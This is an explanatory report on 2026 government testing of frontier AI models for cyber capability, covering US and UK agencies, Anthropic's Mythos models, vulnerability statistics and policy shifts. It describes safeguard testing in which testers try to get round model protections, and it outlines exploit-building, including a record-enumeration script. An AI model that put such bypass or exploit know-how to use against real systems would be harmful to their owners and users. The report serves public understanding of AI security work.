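# Government cyber agencies and the testing of frontier AI models

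## What is being tested, and which government bodies are involved?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The skills that let it write and repair software also let it find flaws in software and work out how an intruder could exploit them. In 2026 the American developer Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from public release for this reason, and other developers soon had models of similar ability, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Governments had begun testing frontier models well before then. British officials have examined them since November 2023, and a unit of the US Commerce Department signed its first agreements with developers in 2024. Much of this work is pre-release testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it to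 customers or the public.

### From flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability.

Suppose a small company sells appointment software to 400 dental clinics. When a patient logs in, the web address of the page ends in the patient's record number, say 20417. The vulnerability is that the programmers made the server check that the visitor has logged in, but forgot to make it check that record 20417 belongs to this visitor. On March 3 a patient mistypes the address, sees a stranger's X-rays and realises why. A thief who noticed the same thing would write an exploit, in this case a short script that logs in once, counts up from 1 and saves every record that comes back. The patient writes to the company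 instead. Two days later an engineer reproduces the fault, adds the missing check and makes sure that nothing else has broken, and on March 12 she sends the patch to the clinics.

Until the patient's message arrived, the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, or has only just learned of, and so has had zero days to fix. Attackers prize zero-days because no patch exists. The danger continues after March 12 for any clinic that puts off the update. A clinic that waits until June stays exposed all spring, and in one respect it is worse off than before, because anyone who compares the old version of the program with the new one can see which check the engineer added and infer what was missing.

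Real flaws are usually harder to find than this one. They may be in a few lines of code among millions, and an intruder may have to combine several of them to gain access. Finding a flaw and building a working exploit are therefore separate skills, and a model may be much better at one than the other. But a model that can find flaws, as the patient did, can often help exploit them, as the thief did, and this overlap causes most of the policy problems.

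### Capability, safeguards and theft

Governments may test three different things, and public discussion often runs them together.

Capability tests measure what a model can do when its safeguards are off. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and account checks that limit what users can get a model to do. Testers prefer a version without them because, when a model refuses a task, they can't tell whether it could have done it. They may ask the model to find a vulnerability in some code, or to attack a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network used to avoid harming real systems.

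Safeguard tests leave a model's protections on, and the testers try to get round them. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has done a good deal of this testing. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes weaknesses in the safeguards of every system the institute tested. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as another released six months apart from it. These results can soon become outdated, since a developer can strengthen or weaken its filters at any time.

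Testing the developer's own security means examining its staff, buildings and networks to find out whether someone could steal the model. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, its parameters, and a thief who copied that file could run it with no filters or account checks and could train away its refusals. In June 2026 President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told defence, energy and intelligence officials to help willing companies with their security. The help may include staged attacks, known as red-team exercises, and assistance with vetting personnel and protecting data centres. Congress had already required guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, in a December 2025 law that the policy database AGORA lists as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*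 (2025).

Testing focuses mainly on capability. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, created the legal label "covered frontier model" for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set through a classified process. The definition does not consider the strength of the model's safeguards or its developer's security. Capability gets the most attention because it determines how much harm follows if the safeguards fail or the model is stolen, and a model that cannot hack is of little use to an attacker even if it is poorly secured. However, a capability score is a poor guide to the risk from the product on sale, because ordinary users access the model with its safeguards on.

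### The American bodies

No statute written for the purpose lets any of the American bodies below demand an unreleased model from its developer, but developers can still face informal pressure. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models without publicly explaining why.

The names have also become confusing. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) reports that Trump has tried to rebrand AI as "super intelligence". Two of the units involved have changed their names to match, but the laws, orders and agreements behind the testing still use the older names.

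**The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD)** coordinates cyber policy from the White House. Under the U.S. Code section *National Cyber Director*, its head is the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and reviews other agencies' budget proposals to see whether they fit the national strategy. Its expertise is in policy and coordination. Other agencies keep their own authority, so the director can make recommendations but cannot give them orders. The director also may not interfere with military or intelligence operations.

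**The National Security Agency (NSA)** is part of the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War. The NSA says it leads the government's work in cryptology, which covers both spying on foreign communications and protecting American systems, and that it enables operations against computer networks. Its staff therefore have experience of both attack and defence. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) lets the NSA's director issue emergency directives to the heads of federal agencies, but only about national security systems, which include classified networks and systems used for military and intelligence work. This power covers systems that a contractor runs for an agency, but not a company's commercial model.

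The AI Security Center, now the Super Intelligence Security Center, is part of the NSA. Congress required it by law in December 2024. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, reproduced in AGORA, lists two functions for the center, which are to develop guidance against techniques for manipulating AI systems or extracting information from them, and to promote secure use of AI in national security systems and the defence industry. Both concern attacks on AI, and neither covers testing what a model could attack, though the law also lets the NSA's director assign the center other functions. The center has no power to compel companies and works with those that are willing.

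**US Cyber Command** is the military command that defends the Defense Department's networks and carries out operations against adversaries in cyberspace. Gen. Timothy Haugh, who then led both the command and the NSA, described its AI task force in GovCIO Media's *Cybercom Task Force is Working to Mitigate Future AI Threats*. The task force's aims include countering AI threats and putting AI to military use. The command can give orders to its own forces but not to AI companies, and Executive Order 14409 does not name it. It could help testers judge which AI abilities matter in a real operation.

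**The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)**, in the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, banks and utilities. It knows much about which vulnerabilities attackers are using and how slowly organisations patch them. CISA can compel civilian federal agencies to act through Binding Operational Directives, but it has only narrow powers over private companies, such as a subpoena to learn who operates an exposed system. By law it also has a joint planning office, whose staff include representatives of Cyber Command, the NSA and the FBI, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute.

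**The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** is the civilian tester. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current name, which adds a second S to the acronym. Its job is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security and to serve as industry's main government contact for testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that in May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had by then completed more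 than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. That record is hard to reconcile with VandeHei's statement that the NSA is the only federal agency capable of red-teaming top models, unless the statement refers only to classified work. Companies work with CAISI voluntarily and it cannot compel them to, although the Commerce Department does administer export controls.

**The Treasury** is the government's lead department for the security of the financial sector, and banks are among the most frequent targets of cyberattack. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text of Executive Order 14409, puts the Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate how they search for vulnerabilities and distribute patches. The department's expertise and legal powers concern banks,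 taxes and sanctions. The order gives it no new authority over AI developers, and companies' participation in the clearinghouse is voluntary.

Since October 2026, a coordinating group that Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force has sat above these bodies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. According to ABC News, its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

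### The British bodies

The **UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI)** is a civilian research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government founded it in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. Its expertise includes cyber, chemistry, biology and the ability of models to act without human direction. Ministers set it up without an act of Parliament, and developers have given it access voluntarily.

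**The National Cyber Security Centre** is the public-facing part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency and the nearest counterpart to the NSA. It advises government, businesses and the public on cyber defence, helps manage serious incidents, and can draw on what GCHQ knows about foreign attackers. It is not a regulator and cannot order a company to submit a model.

### Why use an agency with secrets, and why hesitate?

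An intelligence agency knows unpublished methods of attack, so its testers can set problems whose answers do not appear in a model's training data. They can also judge whether a model's output is new or already familiar to foreign spies. In December 2026, for example, VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. Few people outside a codebreaking agency could judge how alarming this progress was.

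The NSA poses a difficulty for the developer because it also breaks into foreign networks and may want the model to help it do so. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026. Defense One noted that the agency was by then reportedly trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos, partly to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Anthropic was meanwhile in a legal dispute with the NSA's parent department, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it declined to relax some of its limits on military use.

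The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the concerns that officials may ask probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and that a government store of these details would attract hackers. The order calls for confidentiality, protection against insider threats and respect for intellectual property, but leaves officials and developers to settle the terms.

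## What can AI models do with software vulnerabilities?

AI models have already shown, on widely used software, the hacking skills that agencies test for. The work has four steps: finding a flaw, confirming that it is real and serious, building an exploit, and writing a patch. Attackers do not need a patch and defenders often do not need an exploit, so progress on one step may help one side more than the other. Much of the public evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, and gave only to selected organisations.

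### Finding and confirming flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic used the model to search for software flaws. They placed a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and tried again if it was wrong. To keep hundreds of copies of the model from reporting the same flaw, the researchers gave each copy a different file. They began with the files the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw, such as those that handle data from the internet or check who a user is. In almost every case, nobody intervened after the first prompt.

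The team reported zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and thousands of flaws it believed were of high or critical severity. Fewer than 1% of its findings had been fully patched at the time, so it could describe only a few. The oldest had survived 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Two small mistakes in the networking code were harmless separately, but together they let an attacker crash the machine remotely. A 16-year-old flaw was in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Many such tools feed a program random input and watch for crashes, but this flaw appears only when a video frame has far more sections than in any normal video.

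A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. A small criminal group could afford such a search as easily as a software company could.

Models also report flaws that do not exist, so someone has to confirm each one. This is nearly automatic for memory errors, which let a program read or write parts of memory it should leave alone, because a standard tool detects them when they occur. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors partly for this reason. It had earlier sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws found by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. Other kinds of flaw are harder to confirm. The missing check in the dental clinics' software, for example, causes no crash, and only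 someone who knows the clinics' rules can tell that it is a flaw.

Mythos Preview also rates the severity of the flaws it reports. Professional contractors reviewed 198 of these reports. They agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. However, Anthropic sends the most severe findings for human review, so the 198 may not represent the rest.

The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have had a worse experience. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, examined 34 reports about curl from a later Anthropic scanning service. This service leaves more of the checking to the people who maintain the software. Curl's developers had decided that 19 of the reports did not describe vulnerabilities, had accepted six as low-severity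 and had not yet assessed the other nine. Experts had already searched curl more thoroughly than almost any other program, and when few real flaws are left to find, false reports make up a larger share of what any tool produces.

### Building exploits and writing patches

In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but a month later it could not say this about Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues tested both models on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. Firefox's developers had already patched these flaws in a newer version. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way in 29 more attempts.

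Another of their tests suggests that the advance was greater in building exploits than in provoking crashes. The researchers ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash it caused on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little over twice as many. At the top level, where an attacker would control what the program does next, Mythos Preview succeeded against ten fully patched programs and Opus 4.6 against none. By comparison, Mythos Preview was some ninety times as productive as Opus 4.6 at building Firefox exploits.

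The model also took less skill to use. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look overnight for flaws that would let an outsider run code on someone else's machine, and by morning they had a complete, working exploit.

The model found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart on shared hardware, but could not build a working exploit for it. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would also be hard to exploit. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over.

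Criminals have begun to use AI for the same work. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. It inferred this from traces in the code, including an invented severity score. The exploit bypassed two-factor login in a popular system administration tool (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The criminals planned to use it widely, but errors in their implementation probably interfered. Google told the vendor, which issued a patch.

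Attackers may find it easier to start from flaws that others have already published. Google has found that hackers are getting better at using AI to study patches and exploit the flaws they fix (Greig, 2026). Defenders may have very little time to respond. After researchers' AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust software, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within a week.

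There is less public evidence about patches. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at exploiting flaws also made it better at patching them. Microsoft credits AI with helping to fix flaws as well as find them, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). But the research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), and none of them tests whether a model can write a patch. The only one about defence tests whether it can write rules to detect an attack. Patches are also harder to grade than exploits, which either work or don't, because a patch has to remove the flaw without breaking anything that users rely on.

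### Restricted release and Project Glasswing

Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because software makers will be able to remove flaws before they ship their code. They point to tools that test software with random inputs, which people once feared would help attackers but are now a standard part of defence. They warn that attackers could gain the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly.

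Anthropic's Mythos Preview got its hacking skill from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, not from training specifically in hacking. Rival developers were pursuing the same improvements, so withholding the model could give defenders only a head start.

Anthropic used that time for Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to trusted partners, meaning organisations allowed to use a model before general release, usually to secure software or critical infrastructure. The eleven that joined Anthropic at the launch were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 others received access.

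Anthropic chose the members itself, and its stated criterion for the larger group was that they build or maintain critical software infrastructure. A flaw in Windows or Linux affects far more people than a flaw in one company's booking system, so this focused the search on software where a single patch would protect the most users. It also meant that the head start went mostly to large organisations. A small firm that sells software to dental clinics would benefit when Microsoft patched Windows, but it could not use the model to examine its own code. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects could apply through a separate programme.

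Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It discussed the model's abilities with US officials and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. By June, about 200 organisations had access to the model, according to SC Media.

### How large was the advance?

Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as uniquely powerful, and some security specialists suspected it was exaggerating. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and reached one conclusion about exploiting flaws and a different one about finding them.

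For exploitation, it combined the benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). The intervals overlap slightly, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes a step up over earlier models.

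Epoch AI gave two reasons why some people had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some benchmark results came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing members received. Scores on several of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum, which left little room for a better model to stand out.

It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI looked at 21 notable organisations and found that their recorded high-severity and critical flaws exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching, and spending more on an older model would have turned up more flaws too. A fair comparison would give an old and a new model the same code and the same budget. The nearest thing Epoch AI found was Anthropic's in-house test on open-source projects. In that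 test, Mythos Preview triggered a crash in 76.7% of cases and the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%, a real but not dramatic difference.

Two other pieces of evidence suggest that earlier tools were already good at this step. The startup AISLE said that even some small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw that someone else has identified is easier than finding it among thousands of files. The curl project provides a better test. Its developers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Glasswing began, and Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and reported four false ones. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. But other tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so this result shows little about how the model would do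 on ordinary, neglected software.

Glasswing members were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, compared Mythos Preview to an elite security researcher, but said the model had found no entirely new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI cautions that these companies received free credits and are not neutral.

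Epoch AI thought the practical gain in finding flaws was probably fewer false reports and better judgements of severity. The models' skill at building exploits helps, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. These improvements could matter a great deal to a company whose engineers have time to examine only ten reports a week. Epoch AI concluded that the models' abilities were more than hype, and that wide access to them would force software users to patch much faster.

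### What the vulnerability counts measure

Public records of software flaws grew rapidly in 2026. The main catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each reported flaw a number. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reported in mid-November that VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new entries since January, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of them with the help of AI. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), from a German trade site, gives slightly different counts from another tracker, with 97,664 for 2026 so far and 48,150 for 2025.

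Little of this growth came visibly from Anthropic. VulnCheck credited the company with 442 of the year's entries, or about 0.5%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that this count leaves out any flaws that Glasswing members find in their own products and patch quietly.

The growth is clear at Microsoft, which fixed 206 flaws in its June update and 622 in July, according to CyberScoop. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reported that the company fixed more than 1,400 in October, exceeding its previous record for a full year. Microsoft rated at least 78 of them as critical, and attackers were known to be exploiting only one when the patches came out.

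VulnCheck puts the exploited share of all recorded flaws at about 1.4%. It calculates this share by dividing the number of flaws added to its exploited list during a period, whatever their age, by the number of flaws published in the same period (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, 2026). For 100,000 flaws, this gives 1,400, close to the 1,363 entries for 2026 on VulnCheck's list by mid-November. Some of the 1,400 are older flaws, so the figure does not mean that attackers had exploited 1,400 of the 100,000 flaws published that year. Attackers may also yet exploit many of the flaws published in 2026, because exploitation often begins months or years after publication.

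The number of exploited flaws can also rise while the percentage stays steady. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its exploited list in the first half of 2026. If it counted later flaws the same way, it added almost 870 more by mid-November, raising the monthly rate from about 80 to about 190. Google's researchers, using a much narrower count, found a smaller increase. They identified 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

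Even a perfect count of recorded flaws would not measure danger. If Microsoft finds a flaw with AI, patches it and publishes the details, the count rises even though Windows becomes safer for everyone who installs the update. The count doesn't change if a criminal gang finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, although the danger grows. It also gives a minor fault in an obscure program the same weight as one that would let an intruder into thousands of hospitals. Reporting habits affect the count too. Garrity links part of the rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to security companies that began to register many more flaws in add-ons for WordPress, the website software.

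Low exploitation figures cannot show that AI-assisted hacking is harmless. Garrity found confirmed exploitation of only 14 out of 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same as for flaws in general. He concluded that the evidence so far did not justify the hype, and left open whether the rate would rise as more people gained access to powerful models. But researchers had disclosed these flaws so that someone could fix them. If the fixes arrived in time, few of the flaws would be exploited, however dangerous they would have been if attackers had found them first. The data also exclude any flaws that attackers find with AI and keep to themselves.

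### The models of November 2026

Anthropic made a model of this class generally available on June 9, 2026, two months after announcing Mythos Preview. It released the model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards that blocked cybersecurity requests or passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic removed some of those safeguards from the other version, Claude Mythos 5, which it offered to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

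Developers publish test results and risk assessments in documents called system cards. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic reported that the model scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as building exploits, but only modestly above Mythos Preview. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic had released. According to Anthropic, the two models matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal tests, and Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed the newer Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the cyber tests in the card, including the Firefox test. Anthropic's comparisons between its own models show steady improvement after the jump in April, but they do not measure how often the models would succeed against a well-defended network.

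Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9, with improvements in areas such as coding and reasoning. Mythos Preview's hacking ability had emerged from general skills that included these two, so cyber ability has likely improved somewhat too. Fable 5.2 is open to all users, with strong safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

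The price has also fallen. Once a member's free credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes). Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, so a search for flaws using the same number of tokens would now cost about a third as much.

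## How did US policy move from deregulation back to government testing?

President Biden's officials set up the arrangements for federal testing of frontier models in 2023 and 2024. President Trump cancelled Biden's main order on AI on his first day in office, but his administration kept most of the testing arrangements that had grown up around it. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview made the testing of frontier models an issue for Trump himself.

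### Biden's reporting rules

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on October 30, 2023. It covers subjects from civil rights to the labour market, and only a small part concerns hacking, but that part closely anticipated Mythos. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. One of its three examples was a model that enables powerful cyberattacks "through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". A model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards, so the definition depended on capability, as the 2026 one does.

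Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to make developers of these models report to the government. He told the Commerce Department to require information about any training a company was doing or planning, who held the finished model's parameters, and how the company protected both from attack. Companies also had to report the results of red-team tests on the models. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, the reports had to cover any tests a company had run related to finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

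The Commerce Department was to decide which models the rules should cover. Until it did, the rules applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The same order required reporting of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size, running constantly at full speed, would take about 12 days to reach the threshold for models. The amount of computing is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

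Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking.

These rules gave the government information but did not require companies to hand over their models or wait for permission before releasing them.

### The first testing agreements

The government gained access to the models through the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after Biden signed the order and which later became CAISI. In August 2024 the institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. It would study how to measure the models'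 capabilities and risks, and work with its British counterpart on suggestions for making them safer.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. But the agreements were separate from the reporting rules and outlasted them.

Biden assigned responsibilities for testing AI models in October 2024, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. The AI Safety Institute became AI developers' main contact in government and was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release. If companies cooperated, the institute was to test at least two frontier models within 180 days. It would check whether the models could help with offensive cyber operations or with biological and chemical weapons,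 carry out malicious acts on their own, or automate the development of other models with these abilities.

Other agencies were to run classified tests in their own fields and share the results with the institute within 30 days. The Energy Department was to cover nuclear risks, and the NSA was to cover hacking. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of how far a model, if misused, could speed up offensive cyber operations. The law on the center came two months after that instruction and does not mention such testing. The NSA's role in testing models for hacking ability therefore began under Biden, about a year and a half before Trump's June 2026 order.

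Under this plan, if any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the civilian institute would normally tell the developer and recommend what to do. A company would not have to deal separately with codebreakers, nuclear scientists and NIST. The arrangement was sensible on paper, but Biden had little time to try it. He left office before the NSA's deadline of February 21, 2025, and the institute's deadline of April 22.

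On November 20, 2024, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring the agencies together. Its first members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, came from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. The institute chaired the taskforce, and members were to contribute expertise and equipment, develop new tests together, and carry out joint red-team exercises and risk assessments.

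### What Trump cancelled and what he left

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025. He did so through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and other actions. Trump gave no reason specific to AI. The revocation ended the reporting duties and the computing thresholds that went with them.

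Revoking Biden's order left in place what agencies had already done under it. Three days later, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It set a new aim for federal policy, "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any action the advisers found to conflict with the new aim, as far as the law allowed, and could keep the rest. Trump also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

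The 78 cancelled items did not include NSM-25, so its instruction to the NSA remained in place while Trump's national security adviser reviewed all of Biden's national security memorandums. Trump gave the adviser 45 days to recommend which ones to rescind. Neither of the January orders mentioned the TRAINS taskforce or the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

From January 2025, developers no longer had to send the government reports under Biden's order. OpenAI and Anthropic could still give the institute their models, as they had agreed to do.

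### A new name for the institute

The institute's future was uncertain for several months, and Axios reported that it was expected to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI development. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name, and complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

The center's duties changed less than this suggests. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick kept the center's main jobs, unclassified testing and contact with industry, and told it to work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on methods.

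The range of risks did change. Under NSM-25, testers were to consider models that act without human direction and, where appropriate, risks to privacy, civil rights and freedom of expression. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also added work on foreign competition, telling CAISI to look for hidden backdoors in rival countries' AI systems and to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

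Observers disagreed about how much the name change mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), welcomed it as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025) saw a deeper shift from reducing long-term risks and answering to the public to pursuing innovation, speed and global competition. Lutnick's list shows that Carvao was right about the stated priorities, but the testing continued, in line with MacKenzie's view. CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and in January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) described the center as testing the most advanced American and foreign models.

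### What the Action Plan asked for

The White House published its action plan in July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the plan, begins by attacking red tape and Biden's order, which it says "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Near the end, it recommends, as Biden's officials might have, that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and weapons.

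The plan justified testing as a way to compete with other countries. American models were the most capable, so foreign adversaries would probably soon have models with the same dangerous capabilities. Someone who cared only about keeping ahead of China could therefore support testing American models, even if they worried little about Americans misusing them.

CAISI had several other tasks under the plan. It was to:

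- keep its national security tests up to date, together with national security agencies and research institutions;
- recruit leading AI researchers, as other agencies were to do;
- hold meetings at least twice a year at which agencies and researchers could compare methods;
- check Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

The plan also predicted that AI would become more useful to both attackers and defenders as it got better at coding. It proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, through which operators of critical infrastructure could share information about threats to AI security. CAISI and ONCD would help run it. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, this proposal closely resembles the clearinghouse that Trump later assigned to the Treasury.

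None of this bound developers. The plan's passage on open-weight models left whether and how to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer". The law firm Steptoe pointed out that CAISI has no power to issue regulations, so its evaluations were unlikely to lead directly to new requirements. But Steptoe thought they might prompt regulation later, and the plan suggested that regulators eventually explore using evaluations when applying existing law to AI.

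In December 2025 Trump turned to state AI laws in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He still described Biden's order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

### The White House responds to Mythos

AI was already part of White House cyber policy when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a month after the administration published its national cyber strategy in March 2026. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the strategy and the action plan together treat AI as a national security capability, an economic asset and a matter of critical infrastructure. The Center also finds that the strategy emphasizes wider access to security tools, as the June order later did.

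The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* calls Mythos the immediate catalyst for the change in US policy. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5-Cyber, which added to the concern in Washington. Two companies now offered models with cyber abilities, so officials could not treat the problem as limited to one developer.

On May 4 the New York Times reported that the White House was discussing an executive order to set up a working group of technology executives and officials, which would consider how the government might review new models. According to Axios, reports that day also mentioned "pre-clearance", or government approval before release. The Trump administration had spent its first year opposing much weaker measures.

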